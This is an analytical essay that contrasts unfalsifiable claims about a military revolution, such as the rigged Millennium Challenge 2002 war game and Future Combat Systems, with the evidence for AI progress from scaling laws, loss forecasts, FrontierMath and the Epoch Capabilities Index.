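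Restoring the fleet was defensible because thousands of troops had live exercises to carry out, and little can be learned about the rest of a campaign from a game that stops in its first days. The controllers' later decisions are harder to justify. On July 29 the exercise director began giving instructions to Red's staff, bypassing Van Riper. Controllers told Red to switch on air-defense radars so that Blue could attack them. When Blue lacked enough force to take four islands, they scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue's sensors also failed to find the Red commander in the simulation, so from August 5 the controllers scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him.

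That failed search is directly relevant to Owens's claim because Blue had futuristic sensors and was looking for one important person, but the controllers still had to give it the answer.

Van Riper's report is good evidence of the scripting because it reproduces the controllers' messages with their dates and times, although he had reason to be aggrieved and labeled his evaluations subjective. The report also quotes the plan for analyzing the game, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not include rejection as a possible result.

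A trade magazine published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the game had "tested and validated" its concepts. Van Riper told the television program NOVA that he was angrier about sending an unvalidated idea to the forces than about the wasted money. *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025) reproduces the interview.

Van Riper had seen something similar in a 2001 game, which Micah Zenko describes in War on the Rocks. The controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, though Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would have found them. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the game had corroborated its concepts.

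Outsiders waited years to examine the 2002 dispute properly. A National Security Archive researcher requested Van Riper's report in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it, according to the Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

### An army designed around the network

The Army meanwhile began to buy equipment that depended on the theory. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* names Future Combat Systems among the programs that grew out of network-centric warfare. In 2003 the Army started full development of this family of vehicles, drones, robots and sensors on a common network. The vehicles would be much lighter than existing tanks, and their crews would survive mainly by finding the enemy first. If the network missed an enemy, the crews would have only thin armor to protect them from a surprise attack.

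This program did have a published measure of progress. Engineers rate a technology's readiness from 1, when someone has observed the basic principles, to 9, when it has worked in actual operations. GAO holds that a program should not enter development until its critical technologies reach level 7, which requires a working prototype in realistic conditions. In 2005, almost two years into development, GAO found that one of more than fifty critical technologies was mature. By 2008 the Army had reduced the list to 44, and two met the standard. The Army's cost estimate had meanwhile risen from about $92 billion to about $160 billion.

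Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the vehicles in 2009, and the program ended after the Army had spent nearly $20 billion. Gates argued that the vehicles' design did not reflect the close fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, where better information could not make up for thin armor.

Future Combat Systems therefore counts against the claim that older programs had nothing comparable to AI's numbers. Outsiders published readiness ratings for years, the ratings showed very little progress, and the program failed. However, these ratings describe whether equipment works, and even perfect ratings would not have answered Gates's objection about how the vehicles would fare in close combat.

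### What the auditors found in the Gulf War record

Much of the enthusiasm for the RMA came from the 1991 war against Iraq, so the accuracy of that war's statistics matters. That February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the factory that made the Patriot missile that it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scud missiles it engaged. The Army later lowered its own claimed success rate to more than 70 percent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and more than 40 percent in Israel.

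GAO reported in 1992 that strong evidence of a destroyed warhead existed for only about 9 percent of Patriot engagements. That figure is not the Patriot's success rate, because many other engagements left too little evidence to judge. A Patriot explodes near its target, so a crew that sees a flash in the sky cannot tell whether the warhead survived. GAO's main conclusion was that nobody had collected the data needed to establish the true rate.

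GAO's broader 1997 review of the air campaign estimated that the F-117 stealth aircraft hit its targets with 41 to 60 percent of its bombs, compared with the 80 percent the Pentagon had claimed. It also found that many Pentagon and manufacturer claims about precision weapons were overstated or impossible to verify. Even at the rate GAO estimated, the F-117 was far more accurate than unguided bombing.

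Krepinevich had noticed part of the problem by 1992. He wrote that the ability to assess battle damage had improved little in decades, and that American forces had struggled to target mobile Scud launchers. The United States had become much better at hitting targets than at assessing the results.

### Biddle's explanation of the victory

Better statistics would still not have explained why so few coalition troops died. Fewer than 240 of nearly 800,000 were killed in the attack, or about one in 3,300. Many observers credited technology, but Stephen Biddle, a defense analyst, argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology kept losses this low because the Iraqis made serious mistakes.

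Iraqi crews had piled loose sand around their armored vehicles, which gave away their positions and did little to stop American shells. They also often failed to post lookouts to warn of an attack. American tanks with thermal sights could exploit such errors from long range and in a sandstorm. Biddle drew on a detailed computer simulation of one tank battle, at a map line called 73 Easting, in which analysts changed the conditions and reran the battle. American losses rose steeply when the Iraqis prepared their positions properly, even though the Americans kept all their equipment. Losses also rose when the Iraqis made the same mistakes but the Americans fought without their advanced equipment.

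Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Network-centric warfare treats technology as multiplying a force's effectiveness regardless of the enemy. If Biddle is right, the gain depends on the enemy's skill, and the 1991 result against Iraq is weak evidence about a war with a more skilled enemy. The Marines' experience supports his case, since many of their units fought in older tanks and still lost very few people. Krepinevich conceded something similar when he listed "unsophisticated steps" that Iraq could have taken and did not.

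A reconstruction of one battle cannot prove an explanation of a whole war, and its results depend on how well the model represents combat. But Biddle later found supporting evidence from Afghanistan. In March 2002, American forces searched an area roughly ten kilometers on a side before attacking al Qaeda fighters there. Despite having a wide range of surveillance equipment, they found fewer than half of the enemy positions before ground troops ran into them. The area was about one-thousandth the size of the battlefield that Owens expected them to see.

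### What did change

Defenders of the RMA can point to Afghanistan a few months earlier, in late 2001, when small special forces teams passed precise target locations to aircraft, including decades-old bombers, and helped local allies overthrow the Taliban. An AFCEA article stresses that the advantage came from networking existing equipment, and describes it as an order-of-magnitude increase in information sharing. That increase is as large as Krepinevich's tenfold gain, but it is in information passed between forces rather than in fighting power.

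The spread of precision weapons is easier to verify. They made up less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used against Iraq in 1991, and about two-thirds in 2003. Planners once had to send several aircraft against one target, but one aircraft can now attack several targets on a flight. Cebrowski reasonably called the progress in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging" in the foreword to the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*.

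So the defenders are right that the United States fights differently, and the Link 16 trials fit their account. They have much less evidence that these methods work as well against every kind of enemy. Thomas Barnett of the Naval War College asked early on how network-centric warfare would fare against an opponent of similar strength. Another AFCEA article acknowledged that the Iraq War did not settle the question.

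### How the claim survived

Bayes' rule gives how much each result should have changed a reasonable person's confidence. The odds on a claim after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. If American forces are just as likely to fail to find an enemy in the early years of a military revolution as they are without one, that ratio is 1, and such a failure should not change anyone's confidence that a revolution is under way.

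Proponents of the revolution in military affairs (RMA) often made claims that were hard to disprove. Krepinevich saw the 1991 victory as a glimpse of the revolution, and its shortcomings as evidence that the revolution was still at an early stage. This was consistent with his expectation that the transition would take decades and include setbacks, and it may even have been correct. But the same reasoning could explain almost any setback for a generation. A forecast that American sensors would find 90 percent of enemy vehicles in a given area by 2005 would have been much easier to abandon if it failed.

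When someone challenged the large claim, proponents could also retreat to a smaller, true one, such as that Link 16 helps fighter pilots or that precision bombs hit more often. Each success made the talk of a new kind of war more believable, but if a program failed, its supporters could blame the Army's management or unready technology rather than the theory.

The concepts' names also changed. According to Just Security, a later head of Joint Forces Command wanted to "disavow the term" effects-based operations, one of the concepts in the 2002 game, while keeping the approach. *The US Military Rigged a War Game*, published by Spoils of War, likens operational net assessment to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a current program that uses AI to give commanders a complete picture of the battlefield. A new name makes it easier to forget that Blue could not find the Red commander in the 2002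 game. The new program's sensors and software are far better than those of 2002, however, so the resemblance does not show that it will fail.

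## Scaling laws: predicting training loss from compute

Proponents of network-centric warfare rarely made numerical predictions that later results could contradict. AI developers have made such predictions about training loss, and some have been very accurate. This is the best evidence that AI differs from the older defense programs. But few people outside the field want a low loss for its own sake, so the strength of this evidence depends on how closely loss tracks what a model can do.

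### What training loss measures

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the training loss is the average over many positions. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10 percent would have a loss of 2.30. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

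To forecast the loss of a large model, developers train a series of small ones with the same recipe, fit a curve to their final losses, and extend the curve. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, meaning that each further tenfold increase in one of these reduces the loss by the same proportion. Some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. However, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), doubling the model size or the data reduces the loss by only a few percent.

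Kaplan and colleagues also concluded from their curves that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times more text. Developers then built larger and larger models but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

This advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had used the same training schedule for short and long runs, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. With the same compute, a 2.8-billion-parameter model that followed DeepMind's rule beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model that followed Kaplan's. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the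 same compute budget as its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

A trend can hold over a very wide range and still mislead the people who rely on it. But other researchers were able to find the mistake by experiment within about two years.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

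N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five values come from the fit:

| Symbol | Published value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | The loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text |
| A | 406.4 | The scale of the penalty for a finite model |
| α | 0.34 | How fast that penalty shrinks as the model grows |
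| B | 410.7 | The scale of the penalty for finite training text |
| β | 0.28 | How fast that penalty shrinks as the text grows |

For Chinchilla, the model penalty is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34, or about 0.083. The data penalty is 410.7 divided by 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28, or about 0.163. Adding both penalties to 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94.

Making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much compute, since compute is roughly 6 × N × D. The penalties shrink to about 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. That is like raising the probability of the right token from 14 percent to 16 percent.

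Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow ten-thousandfold in four years. If all of that growth were extra compute for a model like Chinchilla, the formula would give a loss of about 1.75. That loss doesn't show whether the model could do an AI researcher's job. The estimate also depends on developers not running out of fresh text for training.

The published constants were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's training runs from a chart by reading the position and color of each dot, and refitted the formula as 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366. This gives losses of about 1.97 and 1.89 for the two models above, so the hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The original figure of 1.81 for the larger model is slightly below the new floor of 1.82, so under the new constants no amount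 of compute would reach it, although the floor is uncertain by about 0.03.

DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Their paper had also rounded one exponent too coarsely, and its error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper's main advice still holds, because the corrected fit recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the outside researchers' check, which relied on data read from a chart in DeepMind's paper. It reads the chart more precisely and supports both the advice and the wider margins.

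Better fitting does not remove all the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that matched each of four sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit, then extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. For the same loss, the most pessimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one, depending on the data set. These are extremes, not typical errors. The gaps are large because the curves become so flat that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. With DeepMind's published constants, a 1 percent error in the larger model's loss is equivalent to misjudging its compute by a factor of almost three.

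### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The best-known forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI's researchers predicted the finished model's loss on company code that they had kept out of the training data. They used no partial results from the run. Instead, they fitted the formula aC^b + c to the losses of models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

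OpenAI used small models to forecast the performance of a larger one, then built the larger model, checked the forecast, and went on to sell the model. Nobody in the SDI program did this for the finished shield, though published data could show how far a laser was from its required power.

The forecast has weaknesses as public evidence, though. OpenAI published the prediction and the result together, so readers have to take the company's word for when it made the forecast, and they cannot tell whether it made others that failed. Its chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and it stated no percentage error. It also withheld the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

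OpenAI also tried to forecast a measure closer to ability, the pass rate on a set of Python programming problems called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For the third-easiest group, it predicted GPT-4's result very accurately from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

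One exception was a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which models judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance had fallen as size increased. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

### From loss to task scores

Several groups have found that two models with the same loss tend to do about equally well on tests, even if one is larger and the other learned from more text. The relationship between loss and performance is much less reliable on individual tests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, performance got worse, improved and then declined, jumped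 suddenly, or followed no clear pattern.

Even the text used to measure loss affected which training data set looked better for a question-answering test. One looked better when researchers measured loss on web pages, and another when they measured it on computer code. On a test of common sense, the results for one team's models followed a clean curve while those for another team's rose and fell, although both teams had trained their models on the same collection of text.

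These results come from small models, none with much more than 7 billion parameters. Small models often score near chance, which can make a trend seem absent. One test seemed to have no trend in one team's models but showed a clearer one in models with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also allow that better methods may solve the problem. Averages are already easier to predict, and the study that produced the 46-task results used low-compute runs to forecast the average error over a group of tasks. But a military buyer usually needs to know about a particular ability, and a forecast of the average can be right even if that ability fails to appear.

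A related dispute concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If so, even a perfect forecast of loss would not predict them.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's reply that the jumps may come from the scoring. Suppose a test requires a five-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3 percent, because 0.5^5 is about 0.03. At 80 percent per digit it will score 33 percent, and at 95 percent it will score 77 percent. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden gain in arithmetic ability.

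Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, answered that some of the smoother scores do not measure ability. A model that gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a higher probability has not improved if it also gives the wrong options higher probabilities. They found that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a certain level, even when measured with continuous scores.

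Both sides may be right about different tasks. Smooth progress beneath a flat score is useful to forecasters only if they know what to measure and can tell when the score will start to rise. The Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes how Marin, an open project funded by the nonprofit Open Athena, tries to do this in two steps. Marin's researchers first forecast a quantity that improves smoothly even in small models, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer. They then use other developers' models to estimate what test score usually goes with that probability. The second step needs models that already do reasonably well on the test, so it cannot predict an ability that no model has yet shown.

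### What the formula leaves out

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training on human feedback had little effect on them. Pretraining loss could therefore be used to estimate much of the difference in ability between models.

The Chinchilla formula covers less of model development than it once did. Developers have put far more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let models reason at length or search among possible answers before responding. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, attributes newer models' ability to work through multi-step tasks to these two methods. The formula has no term for either, so two models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in what they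 can do.

When a model attempts each problem in a set of mathematical problems many times, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts. Extra attempts are therefore most useful when someone can tell which answer is right, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and hard for a battle plan.

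Researchers have begun to fit curves to reinforcement learning as well, but outsiders have less software and data to work with. Feuer (2026), who works on this stage of training at Marin, writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that the open software is immature compared with what the leading laboratories use, and that very little good training data is public. Other new laboratories have bought private data and hired large engineering teams, while Marin worked in the open and produced a model that Feuer places nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) of similar size.

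### Could an outsider repeat the GPT-4 test?

An outsider with enough compute can repeat the method on a new model, as Marin has done. Marin trained a series of small models called Delphi and published a forecast of the loss of a larger one that would use more than 300 times as much compute. The larger model's loss came within 0.2 percent of the forecast. This was a shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's, but it is better public evidence because Marin released the models, the code and the means to rebuild the training data.

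Other researchers have already used that openness. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting Delphi's seven largest runs from the smaller ones. Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula was off by 0.149, which is more than the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute in the example above. Since the formula alone does not predict well, Marin's success owed a lot to how carefully its researchers built their forecast.

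Marin has since tried the method on larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that a model with 129 billion parameters came within 1 percent of its published forecast. In August 2026 the team began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, on 18 trillion tokens. They published the predicted loss, and two weeks into the run Hall wrote that it was "lining up with our predictions". Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the run as the largest open and live training run in history.

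Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that pretraining finished on November 5. The team changed the mixture of training text during the run and later trained the model on longer passages, so a fair comparison with the forecast has to account for any changes the forecast did not include.

The run used about 2.5 × 10^24 arithmetic operations if only the active parameters are counted, roughly four times as many as Chinchilla. That is a lot for a team of ten, and it was possible because the foundation of Lori Huang and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, donated computing time to Marin. Most skeptics in a defense ministry couldn't train a model at this scale, but they could hire someone to examine Marin's records.

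Outsiders can also measure the loss of open-weight models without training anything. The AI company Magic did this in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, testing four such models on mathematical problems it had kept out of its own training data. It measured loss in bits per byte, which accounts for differences in how models divide text into tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 0.678 and Magic's largest model scored 0.587, where lower is better. Magic has a commercial interest in the result and chose the text, and Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text can reverse a comparison. A skeptic could download DeepSeek's model and measure its loss on other text.

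Outsiders still cannot check OpenAI's original forecast, because the company withheld the compute figures and the code on which it measured the loss. The same problem arises with any laboratory that keeps its models and training records private. Anthropic has likewise withheld the evidence for a measurement of how fast its own research is moving. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, offers a partial way around the cost of training by building scaling laws from about 100 publicly available models without training any. For the strongest closed models, however, outsiders mostly have to rely on benchmark scores and on indexes that combine them.

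## FrontierMath: a mathematics test solved in fourteen months

FrontierMath is among the most carefully built of these benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released it in November 2024, when the best models scored too high on older mathematics tests for the results to be useful in comparing them. More than sixty mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for it. Epoch added an even harder set in July 2025, and a model had solved almost all of it within fourteen months.

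### How the test works

The original 300 problems came in three tiers, from difficult undergraduate questions to ones a doctoral student might meet in early research. The best models solved fewer than 2 percent. Fields Medalist Terence Tao thought the third tier might hold AI up for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site QbitAI (量子位).

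Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the harder set. Each author spent several weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run its own programs, using up to one million tokens. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. The model earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

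This makes scoring easy and objective, but the computer doesn't check the reasoning. A model that finds a pattern in numerical experiments can get the point for a correct guess without proving anything. When Tier 4 came out, models had collectively solved three of its problems, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were true but poorly justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem that AI solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas the successful solution was close to Pantone's own.

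### The rise from 5 to 98 percent

These are some of the Tier 4 scores along the way:

| Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | First |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | First |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | First |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

OpenAI made all the named models. Its *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last score to 98 percent and calls the test saturated. Epoch agreed, because Astra had solved the only problem no earlier model had solved.

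The scores before and after the correction are not strictly comparable. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. OpenAI had found more mistakes than expected while testing its models, so Epoch used two AI models to search for suspicious problems and had mathematicians recheck them. In June, Epoch repaired 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and dropped 7. If no model could have earned a point on any of those 19, the highest possible score on the first version was about 62 percent. Some of the jump from 38 to 83 percent probably came from the repairs.

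The errors lasted almost a year partly because so few people could see the problems. Epoch keeps them private to prevent contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, but this also stops outsiders from checking them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) recommends keeping live questions hidden, making the procedures public and giving control to an independent body. Epoch does part of this by publishing its instructions, its code and two of the Tier 4 problems, but the company with the best score paid for the test.

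### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the first version, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the lower three tiers and solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. A company with this access could train a model on the problems or adjust its methods to suit problems of this kind.

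Epoch looked for signs of a leak by comparing the two groups of problems. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of the withheld ones, the reverse of what a leak would produce. On the lower tiers, where Epoch had withheld only some of the solutions, it solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. Epoch considered neither difference statistically significant. The earlier GPT-5 Pro had solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them withheld from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

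Astra's result is harder to explain by OpenAI's access. Its score is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4. Even if all seven dropped problems came from the withheld group, 13 withheld problems remained, and Astra missed at most one of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 36 or 37 of the 41 without any such access. OpenAI's access may have helped Astra a little, but it cannot account for most of the rise.

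### Chance error near the ceiling

A model's score depends partly on luck. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of its two runs, but not the same six. The usual estimate of this chance variation is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of problems solved and *n* is the number of problems. For Astra it is √(0.976 × 0.024/41), or about 2.4 percentage points, which is also the value of one problem. A later model can beat Astra by at most one problem, so the test can't distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one.

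Even larger gaps mean little on so few problems. 量子位 gives Fable 5's score as 90.2 percent, while Vellum, a software company whose blog repeats OpenAI's figures, gives 87.8 percent. The two scores differ by one problem, so Astra leads Fable 5 by three or four problems, depending on which is right. Suppose Astra solved everything Fable 5 did, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would still favor the same model about one time in eight, which is the chance that four coins all land the same way. The rise from 5 to 97.6 percent, however, is far too large to be luck.

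Epoch called Tier 4 saturated because some model had solved every problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead calls a test saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are near the highest the test seems to allow. The paper measures this on 60 text benchmarks by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is e^(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap disappears. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high and at least 0.9 as very high. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, 14 of them very high.

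That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated chance error. They put the square root of the number of questions into the formula, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. They did this to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results, but it makes the chance error look larger and more tests look saturated. When they used the full number, the tests ranked in nearly the same order, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category out of five. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high for a test that every model still fails.

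FrontierMath has the opposite problem with this index. Of five leading models with published scores on the corrected Tier 4, Claude Opus 5 scored lowest, at 73.2 percent. That gives an index of about 0.18, which would count as low in the study. Tier 4 can still separate Astra from weaker models, which helps people choose between them, but measuring how fast the best models are improving requires another test.

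Akhtar and colleagues also concluded that keeping questions private does not prevent saturation. Their sample had only four private tests, so the evidence is weak, but FrontierMath's history is consistent with their conclusion.

### Progress uses up a test

Saturation can be good news, because scores near the ceiling of a valid test mean that models have mastered what it measures. FrontierMath's problems were new and mostly hidden, and two competing companies came close to solving them all, so the progress was real. A skeptic who predicted in 2025 that AI would fail on such problems for many years was wrong, as were some of the people who built the test.

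But the same score cannot support a forecast of what comes next, because a percentage cannot rise past 100. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) write in *EvalSafetyGap* that saturation does not prove a test invalid, but it weakens the inference from small score differences to real differences in ability. Esposito and Zhang explain why tests keep saturating. A question separates two models only if its difficulty is close to their ability, since both will solve a much easier one and fail a much harder one. As models improve, more questions become useless, and fewer people can write replacements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, faces a similar difficulty with its own tasks.

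### Mathematics from outside the test

In autumn 2026 AI also proved results that were not part of any test. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of them came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That proof is also in Lean.

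These results are a check on FrontierMath's scores. The answers could not have leaked, because nobody knew them, and a lucky guess from numerical patterns would not pass as a proof.

They are poorer evidence of how often AI succeeds. Tao raised this in a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarize in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Alpöge, for instance, guided Claude's approach until near the end. OpenAI's October release partly meets the objection because the company disclosed that it tried about 4,000 problems, which gives a success rate of about 9 percent. But it published its prompts for only ten of the results.

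Adamczewski and Bloom built a test to supply the missing rates. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, chose 68 open conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, who posed many mathematical problems. Each conjecture had to be one whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help, for at most $300. Astra settled two conjectures, while four other models settled none.

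With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One was a conjecture that Erdős dated to 1931, which Astra disproved. These results predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so newer models may do better.

A third test, First Proof (2026), falls between the other two in difficulty. Its organizers gave AI systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the anonymous answers. Astra's results on the three tests were:

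| Test | What counts as success | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The right final answer | 40 of 41 |
| First Proof | A written proof that experts judge correct | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | A computer-checked solution to an open problem for at most $300 | 2 of 68 |

The outside evidence therefore confirms that FrontierMath measured real mathematical ability, but it also shows that there was much harder mathematics than the test covered. The First Proof score rose with more computation. A system that academics built on top of Astra solved nine of the ten problems, but it cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone. The experts were less happy with the writing and judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

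Mathematicians also appear to be using AI more in their research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April. Only 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors may have become more willing to mention AI, so actual use probably grew by less than these figures suggest.

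### Joining many tests on one scale

Claims about AGI need evidence from many fields, over longer periods than one test can cover. The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to provide this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

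Each model has an ability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. A computer estimates all these values together to best fit the recorded scores.

Models that took several tests make the comparison possible. Suppose an older model scores 90 percent on test X and 10 percent on test Y, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. The formula places the model 22 points above X's difficulty and 22 points below Y's, so Y is 44 points harder than X. If a newer model takes only Y and scores 50 percent, it is 22 points better than the older one. The formula also predicts that the newer model would score almost 99 percent on X.

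Epoch AI defines its arbitrary point scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

The index's trend has so far underestimated progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, drew a line through the scores up to September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They had deliberately chosen the worst time for such a forecast, just as reasoning models arrived. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

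Epoch publishes the code, so anyone can rerun the calculation, but the result depends on several assumptions, the most important being that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind funded, say this is not true but works fairly well in practice. On tests with more than 40 recorded scores, their formula explained about 81 percent of the variation on average. It did worse where companies had specialized. In September 2026 Astra led the overall index with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so a buyer who chose a model for programming by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for the job.

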